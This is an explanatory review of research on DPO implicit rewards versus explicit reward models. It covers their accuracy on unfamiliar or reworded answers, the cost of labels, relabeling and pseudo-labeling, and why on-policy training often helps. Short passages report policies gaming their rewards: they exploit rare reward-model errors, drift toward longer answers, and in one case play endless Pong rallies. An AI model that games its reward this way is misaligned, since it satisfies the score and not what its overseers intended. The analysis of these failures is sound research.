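On familiar data, the explicit reward won 52% of the matchups, nearly a tie. On unfamiliar data, it won more than 90%. Across five settings with unfamiliar data, the implicit reward was 3 points less accurate on average and 7 at worst. Both rewards lost far more accuracy than that in moving from familiar to unfamiliar data, about 13 points for the implicit reward and 10 for the explicit one. The gap between the two rewards was smaller for the larger Gemma model than for the smaller one, but Mistral, which is the same size as the larger Gemma, had a gap nearly as wide as the smaller Gemma's.

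Lin and colleagues used the smallest model to test new prompts and new kinds of answers separately, and the implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one in both tests. In the prompt-shift test, they trained the rewards on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The same labelers had judged all the summaries, so a change of labelers couldn't explain the result. In the response-shift test, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, and GPT-4 picked the winners by the same procedure as before. This second kind of shift occurs whenever developers use a reward model to score a newer model's answers.

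There were exceptions. The small Gemma's implicit reward was about 1 point more accurate than the explicit one on two of the five unfamiliar datasets after training on Arena votes, and about 5 points less accurate on two after training on Anthropic's comparisons.

### One answer and its paraphrase

In 2025, another team proposed an explanation based on how each reward uses the language model. The two kinds of reward can share a network, training data and loss, and differ only in the last step of computing the reward.

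As a language model processes a text, it produces a list of numbers called a hidden representation, which tends to reflect the text's meaning. An explicit reward model takes the representation $h(x,y)$ of the prompt and the whole answer, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the results. This gives the reward $u \cdot h(x,y)$, where the weights $u$ are called a linear head. An implicit reward instead uses the model's next-token predictions. The logit for each possible token $a$ is $U_a \cdot h(s)$, where $s$ is the text so far and $U_a$ is that token's own list of weights. The implicit reward therefore adds up how probable each token in the answer was given the text before it, rather than using a representation of the finished answer.

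Suppose training takes one small step on a comparison between a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. To keep the algebra simple, hold the hidden representations fixed and change only the last layer. The explicit reward of some other answer $\bar y$ to the same prompt then changes by

$$\Delta r(x,\bar y) \approx \eta\, g\; h(x,\bar y)\cdot\big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is larger the more wrongly the model ranked the pair. If the representation of $\bar y$ is closer to that of the preferred answer than to that of the rejected one, its reward rises. The two answers don't need to have a single word in common.

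The implicit reward behaves differently. Suppose someone asks whether it's safe to freeze cooked rice, and the only possible answers are "Yes", "Certainly", "Nope" and "No". The training data contain one comparison, in which a person preferred "Yes" to "No". DPO raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers the logit of "No" by, say, 1 each. It doesn't change the other two logits, because each token has its own weights. The table shows the result with $\beta = 1$. For the explicit reward, we assume that the hidden representation is a single number, which is 1 for "Yes", 0.9 for "Certainly", −0.9 for "Nope" and −1 for "No", and that training has set its weight to 1.

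| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| Certainly | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.51 | 0.9 |
| Nope | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.51 | −0.9 |
| No | 0.30 | 0.07 | −1.51 | −1.0 |

"Certainly" means the same as "Yes", but its implicit reward has fallen. The four probabilities must sum to 1, and "Yes" gained more than "No" lost, so the probabilities of the other two answers had to fall. "Certainly" and "Nope" fell equally, and the implicit reward will never rank one above the other, however long training continues on this comparison. The team proved more generally that, for one-token answers with fixed representations, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at 50% on tokens that never appeared as training answers. An explicit reward trained on the same data can rank such answers correctly, provided the representations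 already place similar meanings close together.

With longer answers, the effect of training on $y_w$ is a sum over every pairing of a token $v$ in $y_w$ with a token $w$ in the new answer. Each pairing contributes the similarity between the hidden representations at those two points, multiplied by

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[w = v] - p(w) - q(v) + \sum_t p(t)\,q(t)$$

Here $p$ is the model's distribution over next tokens at the point where $v$ appeared, $q$ is its distribution at the point where $w$ appeared, and the first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. In the rice example, $p$ and $q$ are the same, and the last sum is 0.36. Pairing "Yes" with itself gives $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.36$, so the reward for "Yes" goes up. Pairing "Certainly" with "Yes" gives $0 - 0.1 - 0.5 + 0.36 = -0.24$, so the reward for "Certainly" goes down.

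The negative terms are largest when each of the two tokens would have been likely in the other's place, as is often the case with synonyms. Training on a preferred answer can therefore lower the reward of its paraphrases. The signs reverse for the rejected answer, so training can raise the reward of its paraphrases.

In real training the hidden representations change too, and those changes could give "Certainly" some of the reward learned for "Yes". We can't tell from the algebra how much this helps.

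### Rewording the answers

The team's first experiment resembled the rice example. For prompts asking whether a language model agrees with a statement, they wrote four short answers that agreed and four that disagreed. They then trained four small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to prefer the answers that agreed, updating every layer. Both kinds of reward ranked the original answers perfectly. When the team reworded the answers, the explicit reward still ranked them all correctly, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

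An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the implicit reward had learned a cue that favored the wrong answers. Part of the reason may be that both new agreeing answers began with "My", as did two of the four disagreeing answers in the training data. That would support the team's diagnosis, but it would also mean that the 2% depends on the particular sentences they wrote.

They then trained both rewards on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, using six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers and translated them into French and Spanish. For a test further from the training data, they used comparisons of math solutions and code. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the six models.

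| Test answers | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback answers | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| The same answers, paraphrased | 57.9 | 68.7 |
| The same answers in French | 61.6 | 64.5 |
| The same answers in Spanish | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Math, first dataset | 73.7 | 51.3 |
| Math, second dataset | 59.3 | 59.4 |
| Code | 83.0 | 75.4 |

The explicit reward was more accurate on every version of the chat answers. But paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both rewards by about the same amount, between 6 and 7 points, and translation lowered the explicit reward's accuracy more than the implicit reward's. The implicit reward was already about 11 points behind on the original test answers. According to the team, this is because even ordinary test answers are mild rewordings of the training data, expressing similar ideas in different words.

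This doesn't fit easily with the near-tie that Lin and colleagues found on familiar data. One possible reason is that their datasets were larger, with between 22,000 and 340,000 comparisons, so a much larger share of the words in their test answers would have appeared in training.

A second version of the experiment shows a clearer difference between the two rewards. The team trained both on 1,000 comparisons of math solutions, and both reached about 97% accuracy on held-out examples. On solutions from another math dataset, the explicit reward was 98.8% accurate and the implicit reward 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

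The team also checked other explanations. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't close the gap, nor did changing $\beta$ or the learning rate. A model could rank solutions to a graph puzzle accurately without being able to produce one, which counts against the theory that an implicit reward is worse because the same model must also be able to write good answers. The team also tried a scorer with no linear head, which asks the model in a prompt whether the answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. It handled rewording about as well as the ordinary explicit reward. Like DPO, it gets its score from token probabilities, but only after the model has processed the whole answer, which suggests that this order matters more than the linear head.

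When Chen and colleagues scored a DPO model's own answers, its implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o more often than an explicit reward did. The same explanation may account for this earlier, opposite result, because a model's own answers are likely to use wording that its training covered.

### Math and code

After training on chat, the implicit reward beat the explicit one by 22 points on one math dataset and by 8 points on code. After training on math, it also won by 14 points on code (74.0% against 60.4%). The token-level account predicts that the explicit reward should lose its advantage on subjects far from the training data. It does not predict that the implicit reward should do better, and the team did not determine why it did.

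Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage isn't reliable. They tested the small Gemma model's rewards on a standard set of reasoning comparisons, which also covers math and code. After training on Arena votes, the implicit reward scored 73.6% and the explicit reward 62.0%, but after training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward led by 83.0% to 71.7%. The 2025 team also trained on UltraFeedback but used only 2,000 comparisons, and an explicit reward may need more data before it works on subjects that the data hardly cover. Differences in the models and test sets could also explain why the two studies' results differ.

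### Newer and larger models

A newer comparison agrees with the chat results. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can match the style of an answer to what a user wants. For each task, they had language models write four answers that differed in qualities such as formality and length, then write a request to suit each answer best. A request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery should favor a terse, formal answer, while a request for an explanation to give to teenagers should favor a casual one. An explicit 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Tulu 3 family ranked 62.7% of the answer pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for a DPO model from the same family. The two share a base model but may have been trained on different comparisons, which could explain some of the gap.

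Zhou and Li also paraphrased the requests and left the answers unchanged. Two DPO models ranked the four answers the same way for all three wordings of a request 56% and 59% of the time, and the most accurate explicit model did so 58% of the time. This fits the token-level account, which attributes the problem to new words in the answer.

Explicit rewards are also sensitive to wording. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how confidently reward models favored the better of two chat answers before and after the answers were altered. Of the 21 explicit reward models with a linear head, 17 became significantly less confident when words were replaced with synonyms, and 18 when the answers were translated into another language. The three that showed no significant loss after translation were the largest, with 27 or 34 billion parameters. Tulu 2, a DPO model with 13 billion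 parameters, showed no significant loss from either change. But it is only one model, and a reward model can also show little loss because it barely distinguished the original answers.

Research on robots suggests a possible remedy. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes reward models that score a robot's behavior against a written instruction, and whose scores change when someone rewords the instruction. Averaging the scores over several rewordings reduced the errors but required more computation for every score. Training the model to give similar scores for all the rewordings substantially improved its accuracy and required no extra computation afterward. Implicit rewards have trouble with reworded answers rather than reworded instructions, so a developer could adapt the idea by adding paraphrases of both answers to the DPO training data. This would at least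 train the model directly on more of the wording that will appear in new answers.

### What accuracy leaves out

A reward model that ranks answers well isn't necessarily good to train on, because ranking accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the gap. Reinforcement learning compares the rewards of different answers, so the policy improves slowly if most of the rewards are nearly equal. In the UltraFeedback experiment, the average gap between two held-out answers was 1.01 standard deviations for the explicit reward and 0.81 for the implicit one. Multiplying all the implicit rewards by a constant wouldn't raise the 0.81, because the gap and the standard deviation would grow by the same factor.

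Accuracy is also an average over a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones. A rare error barely lowers the average, but the policy can learn to exploit it. Zang and colleagues tested whether sensitivity to wording matters in practice. They used each of ten reward models, five robust and five fragile, to train two policies with PPO, one on clean data and one on data with typos, odd formatting and altered styles of answer. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers. The more fragile the reward model, the worse the policy trained on altered data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The exact figure is uncertain with only ten reward models, but the relationship is strong.

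There is less evidence from training about implicit rewards. Zhou and Li didn't train any policies, but Lin and colleagues did, and they found that further rounds of DPO helped more when an explicit reward labeled the new answers.

Poor ranking accuracy also doesn't mean the DPO policy gives poor answers. In the rice example, the policy answers "Yes" 81% of the time, and the low reward for "Certainly" makes little difference to the user. The error matters when a developer uses that reward to score answers from another model that tends to say "Certainly".

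## How far can a reward model stretch a small number of human judgments?

A reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons can label roughly ten times as many new ones at little cost beyond running it. Its labels are less accurate than the human judgments it learned from, and they get worse as the policy's answers drift away from the answers people compared. Developers therefore still have to pay for some human labels during training, but far fewer than they would need without a reward model.

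A reward model reduces the need for human judgments in three situations. During training, the policy generates new answers, and each one needs a score. Developers also have large stores of prompts and recorded behavior that nobody has judged. And whenever new judgments change the reward model, the data it scored earlier needs new scores.

### What a label costs

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700 human comparisons of short video clips, and the robots performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. In the racing game Enduro, an agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, or about one comparison for every 3,000 frames. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for one Atari game cost about $25, so they saw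 little point in reducing the number of labels much further.

Chat answers take longer to judge. At the same wage, a one-minute comparison of two answers costs about 12 cents. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) reports the same price for an AI judge, $60 for 500 comparisons by GPT-4.

In one experiment, a reward model learned from 5,600 comparisons by a trusted judge, then labeled 64,000 new pairs of answers. The judge was a simple program whose labels were free, but the table shows what they would have cost at 12 cents each.

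| | Trusted judge labels all new pairs | Reward model labels them |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons to buy | 64,000 | 5,600 |
| Total price | $7,680 | $672 |
| Price per new pair | 12 cents | 1 cent |
| Price per new answer | 6 cents | 0.5 cents |

The right-hand column leaves out the computing needed to train and run the reward model. The price per pair would fall to 0.1 cents if the same model labeled 640,000 pairs, but this saves money only if the labels remain good enough to train on. Across four artificial tasks, Singhal and colleagues used 6 to 18 reward-model labels for every trusted label.

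The saving can be larger when the policy writes many answers to each prompt. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline with three rounds of training and 20,000 prompts per round. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a reward model scored all 960,000 answers, and the program kept the best and worst for each prompt as a pair for DPO. A judge who compares two answers at a time needs 22 comparisons to be sure of finding the best and worst of 16, or 1.32 million comparisons for all the prompts. At 12 cents each, they would cost about $158,000, or 16.5 cents per answer. Dong and colleagues trained their reward model on public datasets because they considered new human feedback too expensive for open projects.

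### Rescoring old experience

A robot's reward model changes throughout training as people add comparisons. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by using on-policy algorithms, which discard each stretch of behavior after learning from it. Off-policy algorithms need less experience because they store every step in a replay buffer and learn from it many times. But each stored step keeps the reward the model gave it at the time, which can become outdated as the model changes.

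Suppose an early reward model gave 0.8 to a step in which a walking robot dragged one leg, but would give the same step −0.3 after more comparisons. If the buffer still contains the 0.8, the Q-function will keep learning that dragging a leg is worthwhile. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by replacing every reward in the buffer with the new model's score each time the reward model changes. Nobody has to judge the old steps again, and the robot doesn't have to repeat them.

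PEBBLE also lets the robot explore before it gets any feedback, so that people have more varied behavior to compare. With 1,400 comparisons from a scripted judge, PEBBLE matched the same algorithm trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. With the same number of comparisons, a version of the 2017 method that used PPO fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. When Lee and colleagues tested the parts of PEBBLE separately on a four-legged robot, relabeling improved performance substantially and early exploration improved it further.

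In PEBBLE, a one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from 50 comparisons judged by the researchers. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for a similar robot. Relabeling alone can't explain this difference, because PEBBLE also used a newer learning algorithm and the early exploration.

Methods without a reward model can also rescore old data. Inverse preference learning recalculates its rewards at every update, and a developer using DPO can rescore old answers with the latest policy's implicit reward. The need to rescore is therefore a weak reason to train an explicit reward model, unless the implicit reward is too inaccurate for the data.

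### Letting the reward model label its own training data

PEBBLE's buffer contains many pairs of clips that nobody has compared. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses these pairs to train the reward model itself. The reward model predicts which clip a person would prefer, and the program treats a confident prediction as if it were a human label, a method called pseudo-labeling. The required confidence was 99% or 99.9%, depending on the task, which corresponds to a gap of 4.6 or 6.9 between the two clips' total rewards. Each time people gave feedback, the program drew ten unlabeled pairs for every labeled one.

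The reward model learns little from a label to which it already assigns 99% probability. The loss on such a pair is 0.01, compared with 0.69 for a pair where it assigns 50% to each label. But SURF also cuts a shorter stretch at random from each clip and keeps the full pair's label, on the assumption that a person's preference wouldn't change. The model may be less certain about the shortened clips, in which case it can learn more from the label.

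With a few hundred comparisons, SURF succeeded at a difficult robot manipulation task almost 100% of the time, compared with about 50% for PEBBLE. This result reflects the combined effect of pseudo-labels and shortened clips, and the comparisons came from a scripted judge that never made mistakes. Park and colleagues warn that inaccurate pseudo-labels can do serious damage, and a confidence threshold won't filter out wrong labels that the model assigns with high confidence.

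### Prompts that nobody judged

Language model developers have plenty of prompts without preference labels, including a public collection of 1 million from real users. Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, studied how much a policy gains from training on such prompts. They divided the possible causes of a poor policy into errors in the learned reward ($\varepsilon_r$), training on too few prompts ($\varepsilon_s$), and training on too few answers to each prompt ($\varepsilon_a$). Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward. With no KL penalty, they proved that a policy trained on fresh answers scored by a reward model satisfies

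$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s$$

while for a policy trained only on the recorded answers, as in DPO, the limit is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s + 2\varepsilon_a$$

Each error counts twice because an estimate can be too low for the best policy and too high for the one that training selects. Adding unjudged prompts reduces $\varepsilon_s$, but only more or better judgments reduce $\varepsilon_r$. The formulas show that DPO has an additional source of error, but they give only upper limits, so they don't prove that it will do worse.

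Li and colleagues then ran a simulation in which each prompt was a list of 50 random numbers with ten possible answers, and a small neural network supplied the true reward. Every method started from the same 50 comparisons. The table shows how far each trained policy's average reward fell below the best possible.

| Training method | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.435 |
| Reward model, fresh answers to the same 50 prompts | 0.323 |
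| Reward model, 100 unjudged prompts | 0.197 |
| Reward model, 250 unjudged prompts | 0.192 |
| Reward model, 500 unjudged prompts | 0.186 |

Most of the benefit came from the first 100 unjudged prompts. After that, errors in the reward model were probably the main obstacle, and more prompts could not remove them.

A simpler simulation suggests that the benefit depends on how the policy represents the problem. When the policy and the reward model used the same well-chosen features, the shortfall was 0.087 for DPO and 0.065 for a reward model with unjudged prompts. When the policy had less suitable features than the reward model, the shortfalls were 0.487 and 0.269. A language model and its reward model often start from the same network, so the smaller difference may better indicate what developers can expect.

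Lin and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter language model. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on the UltraFeedback comparisons. They then had the policy answer new prompts, used either the explicit reward or the policy's implicit reward to label the answers, and ran DPO again on the results. The table gives each model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, in percent.

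| Labeler | Before training | After DPO | After one more round | After two more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit reward | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

Neither labeler needed new human judgments. The explicit reward raised the win rate by 3.8 points, and self-labeling with the implicit reward raised it by 1.0, a little over a quarter as much. With both labelers, almost all of the improvement came in the first round.

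Lin and colleagues' result comes from one small model trained on one dataset, and the details of self-labeling can matter a lot. With its correction for answer length, DICE improved both of Chen and colleagues' models more than the explicit reward improved Lin's, though Chen's models were larger and started out better.

Dong and colleagues obtained a larger gain with an 8-billion-parameter model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 10.2% before preference training, 22.5% after ordinary DPO, and 31.3% after the three rounds with reward-model labels. Its scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge were similar after ordinary DPO and after the three rounds.

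### When the policy outgrows its reward model

A reward model is trained on judgments of how an early version of the policy behaved. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning, some agents playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

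Training can greatly change the probability that a language model gives a particular answer. Dong and colleagues cite a training run at Anthropic in which the average ratio of an answer's new probability to its original one exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. In a 200-token answer, raising each token's probability by only about 13% is enough to produce a ratio that large.

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons, then tested its accuracy on pairs of answers from the policy as the policy trained. Even with that many comparisons, the reward model became less accurate on the policy's later answers in most of their artificial tasks, sometimes falling to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

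D2PO updates the reward model during training. The policy writes pairs of answers, the reward model labels them, and DPO trains the policy on those labels. Every so often, D2PO sends a small number of recent pairs to the trusted judge, usually those whose two answers got the most similar scores from the reward model, and trains the reward model on the judgments. The reward model never trains on its own labels, which keeps it from reinforcing its own mistakes.

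In one task, the policy had to fit as many words as possible from a list of 30 into a short text. D2PO needed 100 new trusted judgments to reach a score that took 300 when the policy trained only on trusted judgments. D2PO also learned faster or ended with a higher score on two of the other three artificial tasks, but showed no clear advantage in arithmetic.

Singhal and colleagues also tested D2PO on ordinary chat prompts, with GPT-4 as the trusted judge and a budget of 500 new comparisons. D2PO improved the policy's scores from GPT-4 more than the other methods did. But it didn't consistently improve results on AlpacaEval, so the savings in the artificial tasks may not carry over fully to chat.

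Singhal and colleagues also tried replacing the explicit reward model. When the policy labeled its own answers with its implicit reward, training failed on two of the four artificial tasks and went poorly on a third, but gave the best result on the fourth. A separate DPO model, trained only on the trusted judgments, worked about as well as the explicit reward model. The policy and the separate DPO model both used an implicit reward, so the form of the reward can't explain the difference between them. Singhal and colleagues suspect that training on its own noisy labels made the policy worse at labeling answers.

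A developer could train two DPO models and keep one as the labeler. This would avoid an explicit reward model but give up much of DPO's simplicity, because the developer would again have to store, run and update a separate scorer.

### Mistakes at scale

A reward model with 75% accuracy, about what Lin and colleagues' explicit rewards achieved on familiar data, mislabels 16,000 of every 64,000 pairs. Random mistakes partly cancel out and mainly slow the policy's learning, but if the mistakes all favor the same feature, the policy learns to produce more of that feature.

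A correlation between a reward model's scores and some feature of the answers can look harmless in a sample, yet have a large effect when the program repeatedly picks the highest-scoring answer out of 16. Length is the usual example. Dong and colleagues found that the average correlation between score and answer length was 0.19 for an older public reward model and only 0.06 for their own. Their policy's answers still became much longer during training, and they suspected that the reward model was the cause.

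Comparisons also have a limit that more labels can't remove. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that even infinitely many error-free comparisons, collected throughout training, can fail to produce a nearly optimal policy, because a comparison records which answer is better but not by how much.

Suppose a model can learn to check its work. On six questions out of ten, checking makes the answer slightly worse because it is longer. On the other four, it turns a wrong answer into a right one. If judges always choose the better answer, checking loses six comparisons to four, although most people would accept some longer answers in exchange for more correct ones. Zhao and colleagues compare this to an election, in which a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. They argue that the problem mainly affects strategies that work reliably across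 many situations, including most reasoning behaviors, and matters less for instruction following and safety training. DPO and explicit reward models both have this problem because they learn from comparisons.

### AI judges

Developers can avoid both human labels and a trained reward model by asking a language model which of two answers is better. The quality of the labels depends on the judge. Dong and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a standard set of comparisons, once with only a prompt asking for its judgment and once after training it as a reward model. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

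| Type of comparison | Prompt only | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6 | 99.4 |
| Difficult chat | 44.3 | 65.1 |
| Safety | 71.3 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 73.5 | 86.4 |

A stronger judge could close this gap, but at 12 cents a comparison, GPT-4 cost as much as the minimum-wage worker in the earlier example. At that price, developers had good reason to buy only a few thousand labels and train a reward model on them. That reason weakens as AI judges get cheaper. At a hundredth of the 2024 price, labeling all 64,000 pairs would cost $77, and a developer might decide that a separate reward model was not worth training.

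The case for a reward model is stronger when the labels have to come from people. An AI judge applies its own standards and whatever the developer can write in the prompt, while a reward model trained on people's choices can also learn preferences those people never put into words. Human labor is also unlikely to become a hundred times cheaper.

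## Why does on-policy training with a reward model often do better?

A policy trained on its own fresh answers, scored by a reward model, usually ends up better than one trained with DPO on the original comparisons. Researchers disagree about why. Some of the benefit comes from the fresh answers, and developers can get that part without a reward model if someone can judge the answers. The reward model may help further because a limited number of comparisons can teach a model to recognize good answers more easily than to write them. Most of the evidence for this second explanation comes from one summarization task.

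### Why the advantage is surprising

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, explain why the two-stage method ought to have no advantage. Everything its reward model learns about people's preferences comes from the same comparisons that DPO uses. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can't add information about its source. If $W$ is what people want, $D$ is the set of comparisons and $\hat r$ is a reward model trained on them, then

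$$I(W;\hat r) \le I(W;D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The same limit applies to any labels the reward model gives to new answers. If the comparisons never touch on legal advice, its scores for legal answers rest on what the underlying language model already knew, and DPO starts from the same language model.

Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two routes lead to the same policy under idealized assumptions. The main one is that every reward function the reward model can represent equals the log-probability of some policy the language model can represent, and vice versa. Each stage of training must also reach its exact optimum. In the simplest version, there is no reference policy, and reinforcement learning maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness.

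The proof is short. Reward modeling and direct training minimize the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same solution. If direct training finds the policy $\hat\pi$, reward modeling finds $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning then aims for probabilities proportional to $e^{\hat r}$:

$$\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\hat r(x,y')}} = \frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}\hat\pi(y'\mid x)} = \hat\pi(y\mid x)$$

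The last step holds because a policy's probabilities already sum to 1. A second version includes a reference policy, and its direct method is DPO. This version also assumes that the language model can represent the policies that fit the comparisons best out of all possible policies. Neither version requires many or varied comparisons, so a shortage of data can't by itself make the two routes differ.

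### What happened on a summarization task

Real training doesn't match the theorem. Swamy and colleagues started with small language models that had learned by imitation to summarize Reddit posts, and with about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries. They used the comparisons to train one copy of a model with DPO and another as an explicit reward model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers ran DPO on the best and worst of each batch.

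This is a one-round version of online DPO, in which a policy trains on comparisons of its own answers. The team used the DPO loss with the same settings throughout, so a difference between DPO and PPO can't explain the results.

The table gives the percentage of 600 posts for which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human-written one, averaged over three runs. The figures come from a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

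| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on human comparisons | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Two passes of DPO on human comparisons | 52.2 | not tested |
| Reward-model labels on the imitation model's summaries | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| DPO, then reward-model labels on the DPO model's summaries | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Extra training steps can't explain the difference. For the smaller model, one pass on fresh summaries beat one pass of ordinary DPO by 6.4 points, and DPO followed by a pass on fresh summaries beat two passes of ordinary DPO by 7.1 points. With 600 posts, chance can easily move a win rate by 2 points, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain for the larger model.

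The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the theorem. The smaller DPO policy gained almost 10 points without any new human data, using a reward model trained on comparisons already used to train the policy. This round also improved the policy's score on the training objective, which combines the fit to human choices with the KL penalty, so the gain didn't depend only on GPT-4o's judgments.

However, some of the gain may come from the stronger contrast within each pair rather than from the source of the summaries. The program picked the best and worst of 25 summaries, while the human comparisons covered pairs that various other models happened to write.

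### Explanations that cover part of the gap

The simplest explanation is that fresh answers, sampled from the policy as it trains, are valuable in themselves. Tang and colleagues concluded this in 2024 after ruling out several alternatives. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on those answers come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons. With unlimited time, a computer could work out the best policy from the reward model without sampling any answers. Fresh answers therefore add no information about preferences, but training time is limited, and scoring them may be the fastest way to train the policy to match the reward model.

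The team tested a version of this idea, that extra labeled summaries might help in the way that filling in extra squares makes a Sudoku puzzle easier to solve, even if the original squares already determined the answer. They added prompts that nobody had judged, which nearly tripled the training set, but the smaller model's win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% and the larger model's from 60.8% to 61.2%. The test doesn't rule out a large computational benefit from the first batch of added prompts, because the training set already had about 93,000 pairs, and most of the benefit in the simulation by Li and colleagues came from the first unjudged prompts.

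Another explanation concerns the KL penalty, which is an average over the policy's own answers. DPO never samples answers, so it can't control the probability of those outside its data, such as answer C in the earlier example, which gained the probability that A and B lost. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but they add that measuring the penalty on fresh samples and adding it to DPO narrows the gap but doesn't close it, and that some methods do well with no reference policy. They also point out that they used the same penalty in all their experiments. That argument is weaker, because the same formula can restrain a policy better when the training data contain the answers it is likely to give.

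They also tested whether reward models simply make better use of varied data. When every summary in the training comparisons came from the imitation-trained model, an extra round with reward-model labels still improved the DPO policy.

Swamy and colleagues' results are consistent with the idea that explicit rewards judge new answers more accurately. On held-out human comparisons, their smaller explicit reward model had a likelihood of 0.593, where guessing would give 0.5. The implicit reward had 0.526, or 0.567 when they trained it without a reference policy. Likelihood depends on the size of the reward gaps as well as on the ranking, so differences in scale may explain part of this result. Swamy and colleagues do not consider better accuracy a full explanation, because they still need to explain why two models with the same starting point and the same data should differ in accuracy.

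### Checking may be easier to learn than producing

They favor an explanation based on the difference between checking an answer and producing one. In their example of a maze, a reward model only has to learn that people prefer routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, and it can learn this from a varied set of routes. A policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell, so the comparisons would have to cover every cell.

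For a language model, the next-token logits are like Q-values. When training includes a bonus for randomness and no reference policy, the Q-value of adding token $a$ to text $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_y e^{r(x,y)}$$

where the sum runs over every complete answer $y$ that begins with $s$ followed by $a$. Suppose an answer has two tokens. If it begins with "A", its two possible endings are worth 2 and 0, and if it begins with "B", both endings are worth 1. The Q-values are 2.13 for "A" and 1.69 for "B", so the best policy starts with "A" 61% of the time. A reward model has to score four finished answers, but the policy has to account for every possible ending before it writes the first token. In the summarization task, where summaries ran to 53 tokens, nobody could list all the endings.

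This doesn't yet explain why the theorem fails, because if the two classes match, both methods choose from equally many functions and might be expected to need equally many comparisons. Swamy and colleagues answer that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. If people's preferences are simple, reward training will find a simple reward, and reinforcement learning will then find the best policy for it. The two-stage method therefore considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. They prove that DPO-style training restricted to the same policies would do equally well, provided the policy class contains all of those policies. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction except by learning the reward first.

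Their evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them comes from varying the size of the models. When a reward model picked the best of several summaries, one much smaller than the policy worked nearly as well as one of the same size. Making the reward model larger than the policy brought no clear improvement, but making the policy larger did help.

They also predicted that the advantage of on-policy training would disappear if checking became as hard as producing. They first tested this with two-word summaries, which left the policy almost nothing to plan. DPO reached a win rate of 21.9%, and a round with reward-model labels raised it to 23.2%, a much smaller gain than on ordinary summaries. In a second test, they scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a hidden summary written by a person. A reward model could score this perfectly only if it could also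 produce the hidden summary, so checking was as hard as writing. DPO scored 0.354 and the extra round with reward-model labels scored 0.352, while a second pass of ordinary DPO reached 0.358.

Both results match the prediction, but other explanations are possible. The policy sampled at a low temperature, so many of its 25 two-word summaries may have been identical, which would have left the reward model little to choose from. In the second test, a reward model that couldn't see the hidden text was bound to give unreliable labels, which would hold back on-policy training under almost any theory.

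The explanation also predicts that the gap will vanish with enough human comparisons, because the data would eventually determine what the policy should do everywhere. In the 2025 version of the study, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points whether the team used all the comparisons or only a small fraction. Swamy and colleagues infer that 93,000 comparisons are still far too few. They may be right, but a constant gap doesn't favor their explanation over the others.

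### Can a model learn to check without learning to produce?

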